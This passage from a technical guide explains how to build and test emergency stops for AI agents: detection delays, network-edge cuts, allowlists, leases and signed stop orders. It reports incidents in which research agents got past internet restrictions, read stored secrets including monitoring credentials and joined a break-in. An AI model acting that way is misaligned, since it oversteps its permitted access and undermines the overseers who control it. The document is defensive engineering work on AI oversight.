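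That 2% was still worth saving. At 14:43, while responders were investigating, the agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. Stopping the agents immediately at 12:03 would probably have prevented this.

If the delay is measured from June, deciding to act seems to have taken longer than detecting the problem. Responders had traced the alert of 27 June to the agents' test and found that the agents were using an internal service in ways nobody intended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that another team had seen agents reach the internet without permission a month earlier. On this reading, OpenAI detected the problem in good time and chose to let the run continue. The service then failed under the agents' load late on 4 July, and while restoring it, staff discovered how far the agents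 had got.

It's unclear how much a stop on 27 June would have achieved. It would have ended that run, but the July break-in came from later runs. In between, OpenAI shut down and rebuilt the affected service, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. Without an adequate repair, a stop interrupts agents only briefly. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and that the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp at the time what the agents' unusual activity meant.

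Enforcement took days too, once OpenAI set out to shut down the models behind the test runs as well as the runs themselves. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models most responsible. Six days later they found another version of the model still running, with little traffic, and shut it down.

The simple multiplication is unreliable for delays this long because the number of active agents changes over eleven days. According to Homeland Security Newswire, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

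Rate caps also lose much of their value. If the invoice company took as long as OpenAI to begin stopping its agents, forty copies capped at 1 Mbit/s each could upload about 5 TB. A total limit of 1 GB a day across all forty copies would reduce the loss over the same period to about 12 GB. A company that doubts it can detect trouble quickly should probably set both kinds of limit.

### Shortening detection and decision

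OpenAI responded by setting targets for the two longest delays. Its monitors examine a model's written reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity becomes apparent. For the most severe alerts, the system pages people around the clock. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

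The last rule changes what happens when staff are unsure. On 27 June the people on call let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule they would have needed a conclusive reason to let a severe alert pass. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI was judging its own monitoring and already knew what to look for.

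Faster detection costs money. OpenAI's expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The invoice company would need simpler monitoring, since a program that compares each payment with the list of approved suppliers is cheap to run and doesn't have to interpret a model's reasoning.

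Thirty minutes is also far too long for an agent that pays bills. If the forty copies together make 20 calls a second, they could make 36,000 calls in that time. A research laboratory may be able to accept the delay for isolated agents, as long as the isolation holds.

An incident in September showed how hard the target is to meet. One of OpenAI's research models got past its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued until staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI said the run failed to stop automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The reviewer may well have assumed that the software had already acted, which is a risk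 whenever a person and a program share responsibility for stopping a run.

Pausing the agent first and deciding afterwards also shortens the stop time. In July 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for agents that work on long tasks. It follows the whole session, and if the agent seems to be bypassing a restriction, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. The user may take ten minutes to decide, but this doesn't add to the stop time because the agent is already idle. The invoice company could do the same and lose only some working time to a false alarm. A pause would suit it less well when a payment deadline was close.

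### What "instantly" measures

Vendors advertise kill switches as fast, but their claims generally cover only the last part of the stop time. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes CrowdStrike's switch as stopping agents "instantly". That can refer only to enforcement, and perhaps propagation, because someone on the security team first has to identify the agent and decide to terminate it. Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, made this objection to Cybernews, saying the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time", and the July timeline supports him.

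The security company Straiker claims to take agents offline "in seconds". Shah (2026), in *The Agentic Kill Switch*, calls the product human-controlled, so that figure excludes the time the human takes. ServiceNow's demonstration in Las Vegas also left out part of the delay. It showed how quickly the product responds to a correct alert, but not how long it would take to produce one. A simulated alert had already identified an attack that told an agent to set shipping charges to one dollar and hide the change. The company's president, Amit Zavery, then revoked the agent's permissions with one button.

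OpenAI's post *Control Room* (9 November 2026) describes a central service that can stop any job on the company's research computers within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The software that runs the models checks with this service whether a job still has permission to continue. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) attributes the delay to caching, which means the software reuses a recent result instead of checking every time. Presumably, a job that has just lost its permission can continue until the stored result expires. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

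The 35 seconds run from when the instruction reaches Control Room, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, to when the job can get no further output from a model. The job's own program may keep running after that and could still finish an upload it had started. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published any independent tests of the system or a count of false alarms.

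For the September run, 35 seconds would have been less than half a percent of the delay. Control Room could still have shortened that delay a great deal, because a monitoring system can send it the stop order directly, so nobody has to find the job and shut it down by hand. The gain would come from removing the confusion over who was supposed to act, and would be much the same if the maximum were 5 seconds instead of 35.

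Fast propagation and enforcement matter most to an operator who has already automated detection. With the invoice company's automatic trigger, these two steps account for more than half of the 4.1-second stop time. If they took 35 seconds, the stop time would rise to 37 seconds and the agent's copies could make 740 calls instead of 82. An operator who still relies on an employee to read alerts would gain more by spending on monitoring.

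An operator can measure the whole stop time with a drill. The invoice company could send its agents a forged bill for one cent, payable to an account it owns, and time how long it takes from the first payment to the last one that gets through. Homeland Security Newswire recommends running such drills while agents are working together, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do. The staff on duty should not know when the bill will arrive. If the company starts the clock only when somebody presses the button, it will measure about two seconds and leave out the fifty seconds before that.

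## How is an agent's outbound traffic cut at the network edge?

An edge can block only the traffic that passes through it. If one of the invoice company's forty copies has a second route to the internet, it can keep paying the forger after all three edges have closed. Before the company builds the switch, it has to make the edges the only way out. (An agent that a software vendor runs on its own servers never crosses the company's edge, so this method can't stop it.)

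The company should also set the edge to refuse any agent traffic that no rule covers, a policy called *default deny*. The operator then writes an *allowlist* of the destinations the agent may reach. The invoice agent's list has four entries: the model provider, the mail host, the bank and the accounts system.

Default deny also makes the switch more reliable, because the company stops an agent by deleting its permission to connect. Suppose the company instead allows all traffic by default and bans the addresses of the invoice agent's forty copies when the forged payments start. The ban won't cover a replacement copy that a cloud platform starts at a new address a minute later. Under default deny, that replacement couldn't connect to anything once the company had deleted the agent's permission.

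### Closing the other routes

A common way to send a program's traffic through a proxy is to put the proxy's address in a setting that the program reads when it starts, but this works only if the program follows the setting. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes a stricter arrangement for OpenShell, the company's open-source sandbox. A container, an isolated environment that shares the host machine's operating system, has no network connection, only a private channel to a supervisor program that checks each of the agent's requests against the rules. An agent in a virtual machine has no network device either. A program that ignores the proxy setting therefore has no other route to the network.

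OpenShell's barrier is weaker on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, because it depends on network rules that the cluster's networking software must enforce. Some networking software doesn't enforce them, but Kubernetes accepts the rules anyway, so a company can have a complete set of rules that block nothing. NVIDIA advises operators to verify that the rules are enforced and to restrict who can change them.

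The invoice company should also look for more ordinary leaks. An office machine connected by cable may also have Wi-Fi. A cloud machine may have its own public address, or a private link to the cloud provider's storage service that bypasses the company's gateway. Staff can test for leaks by logging in where the agent runs, clearing the proxy setting and trying to reach a site that isn't on the list, both by name and by numeric address, over IPv4 and IPv6. Every attempt should fail. The test is worth repeating whenever somebody changes the network.

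### Where to put the enforcement point

The company can enforce its rules at five places between the agent and the internet. The table lists them in order of distance from the agent.

| Enforcement point | Information available there | Smallest thing it can cut off | Can someone who controls the host alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host kernel, the core of the machine's operating system | Addresses, and the process behind each connection | One process | Yes |
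| Sandbox proxy | Destination and calling program, plus the content of each web request if the proxy decrypts it | One sandbox, or one kind of request | Usually, if the proxy runs on the same machine |
| Network card with its own processor | All traffic that leaves the machine | One machine or virtual machine, or one agent if the card can identify it | Not through the host's software, if the isolation holds |
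| Egress gateway, a shared exit for a site or cloud region | All traffic that leaves the site or region | One agent, if each has its own address or certificate | No, but the host may pass off one agent's traffic as another's |
| Router | Addresses, ports and volumes | One machine or a range of addresses | No |

Enforcement points closer to the agent can target it more precisely, but an intruder on the host can disable them more easily. The kernel can block one process without affecting the others, but anyone with administrator rights on the machine can delete the rule. A router is beyond the intruder's control, but if several copies of the agent share a machine and an address, it can only cut them all off together.

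A sandbox proxy can also block traffic that never reaches the edge, such as the office copies' calls to an accounts system on the same network.

Network cards with their own processors are meant to be both precise and hard to tamper with. NVIDIA's card, BlueField-4, runs a monitoring system called Sentry. NVIDIA describes the card as "host-independent" and outside both the agent's software and the host's. For cloud companies that rent out whole machines, NVIDIA claims that customers cannot bypass or alter the rules on such cards. That is plausible, but singling out one agent is harder than protecting the rules, because several agents on a machine may share an address. If the card relied on the host to label their traffic, an intruder on the host could change the labels.

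Another argument for the card is that sending all traffic through a central firewall adds delay and creates a bottleneck. It comes from Cisco, a network-equipment maker that sells firewalls that run on these cards, and concerns AI clusters that move data at very high speed. The invoice company's copies mostly exchange short messages, so a central gateway would hardly slow them.

For this company, the best arrangement is probably a sandbox proxy on each machine and a gateway at each site's network edge. The proxy can stop a single copy of the agent, and the gateway can stop all the copies at its site, even if someone has tampered with the machines they run on. Neither requires special hardware.

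### The cut, step by step

When a stop order for the invoice agent arrives, each edge does the following:

```
on stop order for "invoice-agent":
    delete all its permissions, including its route to any model
    save the change, so that restarting the edge does not undo it
    close all its open connections
    tell the cloud platform to start no new copies (do not wait for a reply)
    leave the management and logging rules in place
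    for 10 seconds, count the bytes it sends
    if the count is above zero, block its whole address range and alert staff
```

The name "invoice-agent" has to correspond to something the edge can match in the traffic, such as an address range or a certificate. The simplest solution is to give the copies and their sub-agents an address range that nothing else uses. If the office copies share an address with the staff's computers, the company can't block one without the other. A block on "invoice-agent" won't stop a sub-agent that runs elsewhere under a different name.

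OpenShell also checks which program is making the connection. It records a digital fingerprint of each authorised program and refuses the connection if the file later changes. It can authorise a program based on which program started it, so a tool launched by the harness may share the harness's permission and lose it when the harness is cut off. NVIDIA warns that a broad pattern in the list of programs, such as one that matches every file, defeats the purpose of the check.

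Deleting the permissions stops new connections, but OpenShell's approval feature could undo this. When an agent tries to reach a destination that isn't on its list, OpenShell blocks the request and shows it to the operator, who can approve it. Forty copies that have just lost their access could produce a long queue of these requests, and each approval would reopen a route. Staff should refuse them all until the stop is over.

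A new firewall rule may not affect connections that are already open. Many firewalls check their rules only when a connection opens. They record each permitted connection in a table and let later traffic through if it matches an entry, which saves time and lets replies back in. Web software also tends to keep a connection open and send many requests over it, so a copy could keep paying bills over a connection to the bank that it opened before 2 p.m. In one minute, the forty copies could make 1,200 more calls this way.

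The edge has to delete those table entries or send both ends a signal that closes the connection. It should delete the permissions first, because most web software reconnects automatically. Otherwise, a copy could reconnect before the permissions were deleted, and the new connection would stay open afterward.

A proxy can have the same gap. According to the May 2026 version of NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, when an operator changes the rules on a running sandbox, OpenShell closes the existing connection for ordinary web traffic that the proxy inspects before it forwards another request. The client then has to reconnect under the new rules. But streams that the proxy has already passed on continue, including WebSocket connections, which stay open for messages in both directions, and long replies that a server sends piece by piece. A copy uploading at 100 Mbit/s over such a stream would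 send another 750 MB for every minute it stayed open. Destroying the sandbox would presumably end the stream, as would closing the connection at a gateway further out.

The agent's connection to its model needs a separate check, because it may not follow the same rules as other traffic. In the May version of OpenShell, model calls went to a special address that the network policy didn't cover, and operators configured them separately. An operator who emptied the network policy would probably have cut the agent off from the bank but left it able to call its model. By November, NVIDIA had changed this so that a sandbox could reach a model provider only if the operator had attached that provider to it and the policy listed the provider's address. Deleting the permissions then blocks both the main model and any fallback provider.

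Cutting the agent's link to its model at the same time as its other connections also limits how the agent can respond. When a request breaks an enforced rule, OpenShell returns an error message describing the violation. A harness would normally pass this message to the model, which might look for another way to finish the job. If the link is already cut, the model never receives the message.

The order to start no new copies goes to the cloud platform, which may not respond. The company can cut traffic at the edge without waiting for a response, because a new copy with no permissions can do little beyond the edge. Relaunching is still a nuisance, and it becomes dangerous if the new copy comes with new permissions. An OpenShell sandbox takes its initial rules from a file the company supplies at creation. If the company empties a running sandbox's rules and the platform then replaces the sandbox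 from the original file, the new one starts with all the access that file allows, so the company has to change the file too.

Staff still need to reach the machines after the cut to find out what the agent did. They should have a separate management route that accepts connections only from the company's administrators and that the agent can't use. The logs also need a route, but an agent that can write anything into a log can send data wherever the log goes. It is safer for the enforcement point to record the traffic itself and send the record to a store that the company controls. MuleSoft says its product chains the records of each stop together with hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data, so altering an old entry would break the chain.

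The last two lines of the procedure check that the cut has worked. OpenShell's command for changing the rules can wait until the sandbox reports that it has loaded them, and it returns different codes for success, an invalid policy and a timeout. In NVIDIA's examples, each command changes one named sandbox, so a script that stops forty copies has to check forty results. A success code shows only that the new rules are in place. Counting bytes at the gateway also catches the streams that the rules didn't touch.

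### What an allowlist lets through

In the invoice example, the allowlist does not prevent the fraud, because the forged payments go through the agent's own account to the bank, which is on the list. The list would prevent a copy from uploading the supplier files to an unknown website, but the copy could still email them to anyone, because the mail host is also on the list.

NVIDIA warns that every destination on the allowlist is a possible route for stolen data, including credentials and the agent's conversation history. Large shared services carry the most risk. If the list includes a cloud storage provider, the agent can access its operator's files there and perhaps a stranger's account as well. OpenAI had this problem in July 2026, when its test agents reached the internet by misusing an internal service that was open to them.

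The operator can allow only particular requests to a destination, rather than all traffic to it. OpenShell, for example, can inspect web requests and let an agent read from a service but not change anything there. For the bank, the company could permit the request that lists past payments and send new payments through a program that checks each payee against the approved suppliers. This takes much more work than listing four addresses, and Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* points out that the organisation deploying the agent has to write the rules itself.

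The default setting can also mislead. When OpenShell inspects requests, it starts in *audit* mode, which logs requests that break the rules but still forwards them. NVIDIA recommends starting this way to check the rules, then switching to enforcement, which is reasonable during setup. But if nobody makes the switch, a rule against new payments will log the payments to the forger and let them through. In an emergency, removing the bank from the list is safer than adding a rule against payments.

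According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*, OpenShell's supervisor can also use a prover, a program that applies formal logic to the permissions in a policy. The prover could catch a rule that permits more than its author meant, but it can't verify that a permitted payment goes to a real supplier.

### Limiting how much gets out

An allowlist leaves some routes open, so a bandwidth cap is a useful second limit. It works best when the data worth protecting is large and normal traffic is small.

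An example is an AI laboratory protecting a model's *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anybody with a copy can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 1 TB. Thieves could copy it in 33 minutes at 4 Gbit/s, the total bandwidth of the invoice company's forty copies. With a cap of 1 Mbit/s on each of forty machines, they would need 2.3 days. With a cap of 1 Mbit/s on the whole site, they would need 93 days, which gives the laboratory a good chance of noticing the theft.

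The last two figures differ only because of where the laboratory applies the cap. A cap on each connection is weaker still, because a program can open many connections. The cap should cover the combined traffic from the protected systems, and a laboratory with several edges has to divide the cap among them.

Such a low cap would be tolerable because a model's replies are short. Models write in word fragments called tokens. At about four bytes per token, 1 Mbit/s could carry around 31,000 tokens a second before any overhead, which may be enough for several hundred users at once. A popular service would need more bandwidth, which thieves could use too. They could also halve the time needed to copy the weights out by storing each weight in half a byte, with some loss of quality.

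The invoice company has less to gain, because its supplier files are far smaller than a model. The company also needs a separate limit on payments, which a router can't apply because it has no information about what a message means.

### The British advice to "pull the plug"

On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace the advice.

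The NCSC's advice sets out four levels of restriction on an agent's network access. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* says they range from unrestricted access to no external access, with a model that the organisation hosts locally. The invoice agent can't do its job at the strictest level because it has to reach the bank and receive mail. For agents that need some access, the NCSC recommends blocking traffic by default and permitting only what is on an allowlist. If an allowlist can't give enough control, the NCSC suggests a proxy that understands the service and holds unusual communications for a person to approve.

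A second scale covers the machine, from an agent that runs alongside other work with no isolation to one that has dedicated hardware. Dedicated hardware would also make a kill switch simpler, because the operator could block all traffic from the machine without disrupting anything else. The NCSC warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of how those layers are configured.

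The NCSC says an operator should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately in an emergency. Stopping the agent's process may not be enough. Turner says the operator may also need controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt the agent's communication with the systems that run its model.

The second of these controls matters most at the top of the NCSC's scale, where the model runs locally and there is no outside traffic to cut. The operator then needs a separate point at which to break the link between the harness and the model. The NCSC also recommends keeping the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the model service apart where possible. If the harness and the model run on different machines, the operator can block the traffic between them on the network. If they share a machine, the operator may have to kill a process or switch the machine off.

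The advice sensibly includes the network cut as one part of a halt. At least in these accounts, it sets no time limit for a halt and leaves operators to decide how fast it should be.

### What the products of 2026 claim to cut

NVIDIA, CrowdStrike and MuleSoft offer products that cover parts of this procedure. The products cut different things, and some advertised functions are not yet widely available.

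| Product | What the company says it cuts | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA OpenShell | Any connection its rules don't permit, including calls to a model | Available as open-source software |
| NVIDIA Sentry | An agent that tries to cross its software boundary | Optional; needs supported NVIDIA hardware |
| CrowdStrike AI Kill Switch | The running agent, its ability to relaunch and its access to the company network | Available, except that stopping the agent on its own machine is to come "soon" |
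| MuleSoft Agent Kill Switch | Traffic to every model proxy and to other agents | Available, according to MuleSoft |

OpenShell comes closest to the procedure above, and NVIDIA publishes enough detail for an operator to see where it falls short. The operator has to build the emergency stop from OpenShell's access controls by writing a script that empties the rules for every sandbox, closes the remaining streams and checks the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* reports that NVIDIA announced OpenShell's broad availability and Sentry together on 28 September.

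Sentry is harder to assess. Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries* reports NVIDIA's claim that Sentry can inspect an agent's requests and responses and verify its identity. NVIDIA (2026) says in *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* that it contains threats "in milliseconds". HotHardware found few details to explain that figure, and the figure can't include the time needed to recognise a problem that breaks no rule. A payment to a forger, sent to the right bank by the right program, stays within the agent's software boundary, so Sentry would stop it only if somebody had written a rule about payees or some other sign of fraud.

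Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that in the Vera Rubin POD, one of NVIDIA's server designs, the card sits on the path between the agent and its model. A cut there would break the loop even when the model is local, a case that an edge firewall misses. At launch, though, Sentry worked only on NVIDIA's own servers, so the invoice company would have to buy new machines to use it for the copies in its office.

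CrowdStrike's kill switch works only at a gateway for now, and not yet on the endpoint, the machine where the agent runs. CrowdStrike confirms this limit in its announcement, yet inconsistently says there that the product is available today and that a defender can terminate an agent "where it runs". When CrowdStrike (2026) introduced Falcon Guardian, the wider product, on 1 September, it called the endpoint "the control point for AI agent security". By that standard, the kill switch launched without its most important part. Stopping an agent at a gateway is still valuable if its traffic has to go through that gateway.

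CrowdStrike also says the agent loses its "enterprise network access". It doesn't specify whether this covers direct internet connections, such as a laptop's on home Wi-Fi, or streams that are already open. Buyers should ask about both.

MuleSoft's block covers an agent's traffic to other agents and to its model proxies, but the announcement doesn't mention the harness's direct calls to tools. If the invoice agent reaches the bank without going through MuleSoft's software, the company also has to block that traffic at its own network edge.

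A buyer can check most of these claims in an afternoon. Its staff have one copy of the agent start a large upload of dummy data over a long-lived stream, have a second copy pay one-cent bills as in the drill, and then give the stop order. They watch the traffic at the router, which doesn't depend on the vendor's software, to see whether either copy sends anything more.

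## How does a stop order reach every agent when the cloud is unreachable?

An edge closes only after it receives the stop order, which may have to cross a network that has just failed. Suppose the invoice company's control service, which records and distributes stop orders, runs in one of its two cloud regions. The agent's forty copies start paying forged bills, and at the same time the management services in that region stop responding. The machines there keep running, so the copies keep paying. Staff need a way to stop all forty copies without using the control service or logging in to the cloud provider.

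### Pushing the order or polling for it

The control service can *push* the order by opening a connection to each enforcement point and sending it. Or each enforcement point can *poll*, checking with the control service every few seconds for a change. Internet standards exist for sending notices of security events, such as a disabled account, by either method.

Pushing is fast, and under *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* by Backman, Jones and colleagues, the recipient's reply shows the sender whether the notice arrived. The invoice company's staff could therefore see which edges had not confirmed a stop. But an edge that has lost contact can't distinguish between an order that was lost and one that was never sent, so it continues to let traffic through.

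Backman and colleagues' *Poll-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* covers the other method, polling. An edge that polls every two seconds receives an order after one second on average. If contact breaks, the edge's own request fails, a warning that pushing does not provide. The edge can then fail open or closed, as the company has chosen. Polling also needs only outgoing connections, so an attacker has fewer ways in.

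A company can push stop orders for speed and use polling to catch any that went missing. Neither method reaches a site with no connection.

### Storing the stop as a record

Even on a perfect network, sending the order once is not enough. If the cloud platform replaces a dead copy at 2:05, the replacement starts after the message has gone out. The control service should store the stop as a record, which every edge reads when it starts and every new copy reads before it begins work:

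```
agent:      invoice-agent
state:      stopped
number:     25
issued:     14:01:10, duty manager
signature:  (see below)
```

The record stays in force until a person changes it. A new copy that can't read the record should not start, since the record may exist but be unreachable while the control service is down.

Plouviez's *Introducing Quicksilver* describes the system that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, built to distribute its settings as stored records. Each server keeps its own copy and checks a server above it for changes. Changes are numbered consecutively, so a server that receives number 25 after number 23 can detect the gap. Some upper servers keep enough history for a server to catch up after a week offline.

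Quicksilver replaced a system that tracked changes by time and could miss one without anyone noticing. After a crash, that system could also replay days of old changes, temporarily restoring outdated settings. In a kill switch, such a replay would give a stopped agent its permission back. Each edge should therefore save the highest change number it has accepted and reject any change with a lower number.

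A server with outdated settings can appear to work normally, which Plouviez says makes a delay harder to detect than a complete failure. Cloudflare writes a regular time signal at the source and measures how old it is at each server. The invoice company could do the same and raise an alarm if any edge falls more than ten seconds behind.

### What fast distribution broke at Cloudflare

Quicksilver delivers a change to 90% of Cloudflare's servers within seconds, according to *Code Orange* (2025), a plan Cloudflare published after two outages. A stop order has to reach the other 10% too, because if it reached only 90% of the invoice agent's copies, four would still be paying the forger. The speed is also risky. In both outages, a faulty change spread across the network before anyone could catch it.

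Prince's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025) traces the first outage to a change in database permissions. The change doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's servers use to recognise automated traffic. The larger file exceeded a fixed limit, causing software that routes customers' traffic to fail. Cloudflare's systems produced a new file every five minutes. At first only some of these files were bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Errors began at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Prince's listed remedies included "more global kill switches for features".

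Seventeen days later, on 5 December, a kill switch set off the second outage. Cloudflare was raising a limit in its firewall to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal testing tool couldn't handle the new limit, so engineers turned it off with a kill switch designed to disable misbehaving firewall rules. They had used the switch several times before and followed the written procedure, but had never applied it to a rule that runs another set of rules. The older version of Cloudflare's software skipped the rule correctly, but a years-old bug then made it crash while looking up the result the rule would have produced.

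The change reached the whole network in about a minute and broke websites of customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Engineers reversed it 24 minutes after sending it, and the reversal took about another minute to spread. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) discusses the switch under the apt heading "Burned by a system designed to improve reliability". A kill switch that has worked on one kind of target may fail on another, so the invoice company should also test its switch on an agent with sub-agents and on one in the middle of an upload.

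A kill switch ended an earlier outage at Cloudflare, in July 2019. Engineers decided at 14:02 on a "global termination" of a set of faulty firewall rules, and traffic recovered at 14:09. Recovery took seven minutes from the decision, although Cloudflare advertises distribution in seconds.

By May 2026 Cloudflare had changed how it distributes most settings. *Code Orange* (2026) describes a new system, Snapstone, that releases changes gradually, monitors the network's health and automatically reverses a change that causes problems. A server that can't read a new setting keeps the last one that worked. If there is none, the server fails open or closed, depending on which does less harm. One change made as part of this work, meant to replace a risky manual process, led to another outage on 20 February (Cloudflare, 2026).

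These rules suit ordinary settings, but each could defeat a stop order. A gradual release would leave most copies running while the first few stopped. A health monitor might mistake the sudden loss of the agent's traffic for a fault and reverse the stop. An edge that couldn't read the stop record would fall back on its last good settings, which permit the agent. Stop orders therefore need their own route, with no staging or automatic reversal, and a simple format that every edge has already processed in drills. The company should still release everything else gradually, including new versions of the software that reads the stop records.

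### Leases

If an edge relies only on a stored record and loses contact, it keeps using the last version it received. Cloudflare designed its system to do this for websites because, according to Plouviez, each data centre must keep serving visitors even when cut off from central control. But an agent's permission from 1:59 p.m. could then last all afternoon.

With a lease, an agent's permission to act expires unless it is renewed. Suppose each of the forty copies has a sandbox proxy that allows traffic only while it holds a valid 30-second lease, which it renews every 10 seconds. The renewal fails if the control service refuses it after a stop order or is unreachable. The copy can then keep running for at most 30 seconds after its last renewal, plus any clock error. Together the copies could make 600 tool calls in that time.

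The clock error depends on how the proxy measures the lease. If the lease carries an expiry time and the proxy's clock is five seconds slow, the copy gets five extra seconds. It's safer for the proxy to count 30 seconds on its own timer, starting when it sends the renewal request. A timer that runs slow by one part in ten thousand then adds only three milliseconds. If the count started when the reply arrived, a slow network or an attacker who held the reply back could lengthen the lease.

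Leases also cause false stops. Suppose renewals fail independently 1% of the time, and three failures in a row let the lease expire. The probability of three failures in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. Each copy attempts 8,640 renewals a day, so forty copies make 345,600 attempts:

false stops per day = 345,600 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.35

That is about one false stop every three days. The third renewal attempt has to go out slightly before the lease expires. If it is too late, two failures are enough to stop a copy, and false stops rise to about 35 a day. The next table shows the same calculation for three lease lengths, all with a renewal every 10 seconds.

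| Lease | Failures in a row that stop a copy | False stops among 40 copies, if failures are independent | Most tool calls after the last renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 2 | 35 a day | 400 |
| 30 s | 3 | One every three days | 600 |
| 40 s | 4 | One every nine or ten months | 800 |

The figures that favor the 40-second lease assume that renewals fail independently, but real renewals fail together when a cable breaks, a certificate expires or the control service crashes. The company would also measure a 1% failure rate if the control service were down for a single 14-minute stretch every day. Each outage would stop all forty copies even with the 40-second lease, causing 40 false stops a day, more than a hundred times the estimate.

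Cloudflare's December outage lasted 25 minutes, long enough for 150 lease renewals in a row to fail. Lengthening the lease is a poor defence against outages, because a lease that outlasted this one would let the forty copies make 30,000 calls after a stop order.

The company could instead run a second control service with another cloud provider and let each proxy renew its lease from either. A stop order would then have to reach both services, because one that missed it would keep renewing leases. The company could also put a small control service at each site. Agents at a site that lost its outside connection would keep working, but head office couldn't stop them remotely. For an agent that pays bills, a few false stops are probably better than either risk, since most invoices can wait half an hour.

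*Disconnected but resilient* (Meyer and Larmanjat, 2026), written for Google Cloud, recommends that agents in vehicles, drones and factories switch to a smaller model on their own hardware and carry on when they lose their connection. It also says operators should be able to halt rogue agents in disconnected environments, but doesn't explain how the order would arrive. A lease would provide a way, but some agents can't simply stop, so its expiry would have to put the machine into a safe state. For example, a drone should land when its lease runs out, because cutting its controls in the air would be worse than letting it fly.

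After an outage, thousands of proxies renewing their leases at the same moment could overload the control service. Cloudflare had a similar problem after it repaired the November fault, when so many customers tried to log in at once that the dashboard, the website where they change their settings, faltered again for most of an hour. Adding a random delay to each proxy's retry spreads the load.

### Stopping a site by hand

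A lease does not help if the agents can still reach the control service but the staff can't. The service keeps renewing the leases because nobody can send it a stop order.

On 18 November, many Cloudflare customers were locked out in this way. The dashboard mostly worked, but its login page depended on Turnstile, another Cloudflare product, which had failed. Cloudflare says only customers who were already logged in or had a token for automated access could make changes. Prince adds that changes to Access, the product that controls logins to a company's own applications, failed or spread very slowly, while existing sessions were unaffected. If an operator relied on Access to shut out an agent, the order could have failed or been delayed while the agent stayed logged in.

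Each site should therefore have a manual switch that works without the control service. In the invoice company's office, this could be a button wired to the edge. Unplugging the edge would also work, but it would cut off the staff's own connections. The edge should combine the manual switch with the other two controls:

```
allow the agent's traffic only if
    the local switch is set to "run"
    and the newest record has the state "running"
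    and the lease has not expired
```

Any of the three conditions can stop the agent, and none can override the others. During the outage, a person can press the button without a password or a connection.

Staff can't physically switch off machines in a rented cloud region, but leases offer a substitute. If the control service runs on a machine in the office, staff can switch that machine off, and all forty copies, in every region, stop within 30 seconds. The disadvantage is that the cloud copies then depend on the office's internet connection, and a power cut there stops them all.

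The separate management route to the machines also has to work during an outage. For a small company, it could be a mobile connection from a different carrier, with its own accounts that bypass the usual login system. The separate accounts matter as much as the connection. During both outages, Cloudflare found that its own security systems blocked engineers from the tools they needed, and some of those tools depended on services that had failed. Cloudflare says it has since built backup ways to log in to 18 key services and held a drill with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026. The invoice company could hold a much smaller drill by disabling its normal login for an hour and having the employee on duty stop the agent.

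### Which orders an edge should accept

The control service should sign each order with a secret key. Otherwise, a stranger who sent a correctly formatted message could halt the company's payments or restart an agent that staff had stopped. The edge checks the signature with a matching public key stored on its own disk, so the check works with no outside connection.

If only the cloud service holds the signing key, nobody can issue a valid order when the cloud is down. The company should keep a second key on a hardware device in the office safe. It also needs a rule for conflicts, because the office and the cloud service might both issue an order numbered 26. The simplest rule is that a stop order overrides any other order with the same number.

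An attacker could record a genuine "running" order and send it again after a stop. This is called a *replay*, and the old order's signature would still be valid. The edge rejects the order because its record number is lower than one the edge has already accepted. To protect the leases, each proxy can include a fresh random number in its renewal request and require the control service to sign and return that number. The proxy can then reject an old reply because it contains the wrong number.

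An attacker could block the stop order instead of forging one. If the attacker blocks the renewals too, the leases run out. If the attacker blocks only the stop orders, the control service still refuses the next renewal.

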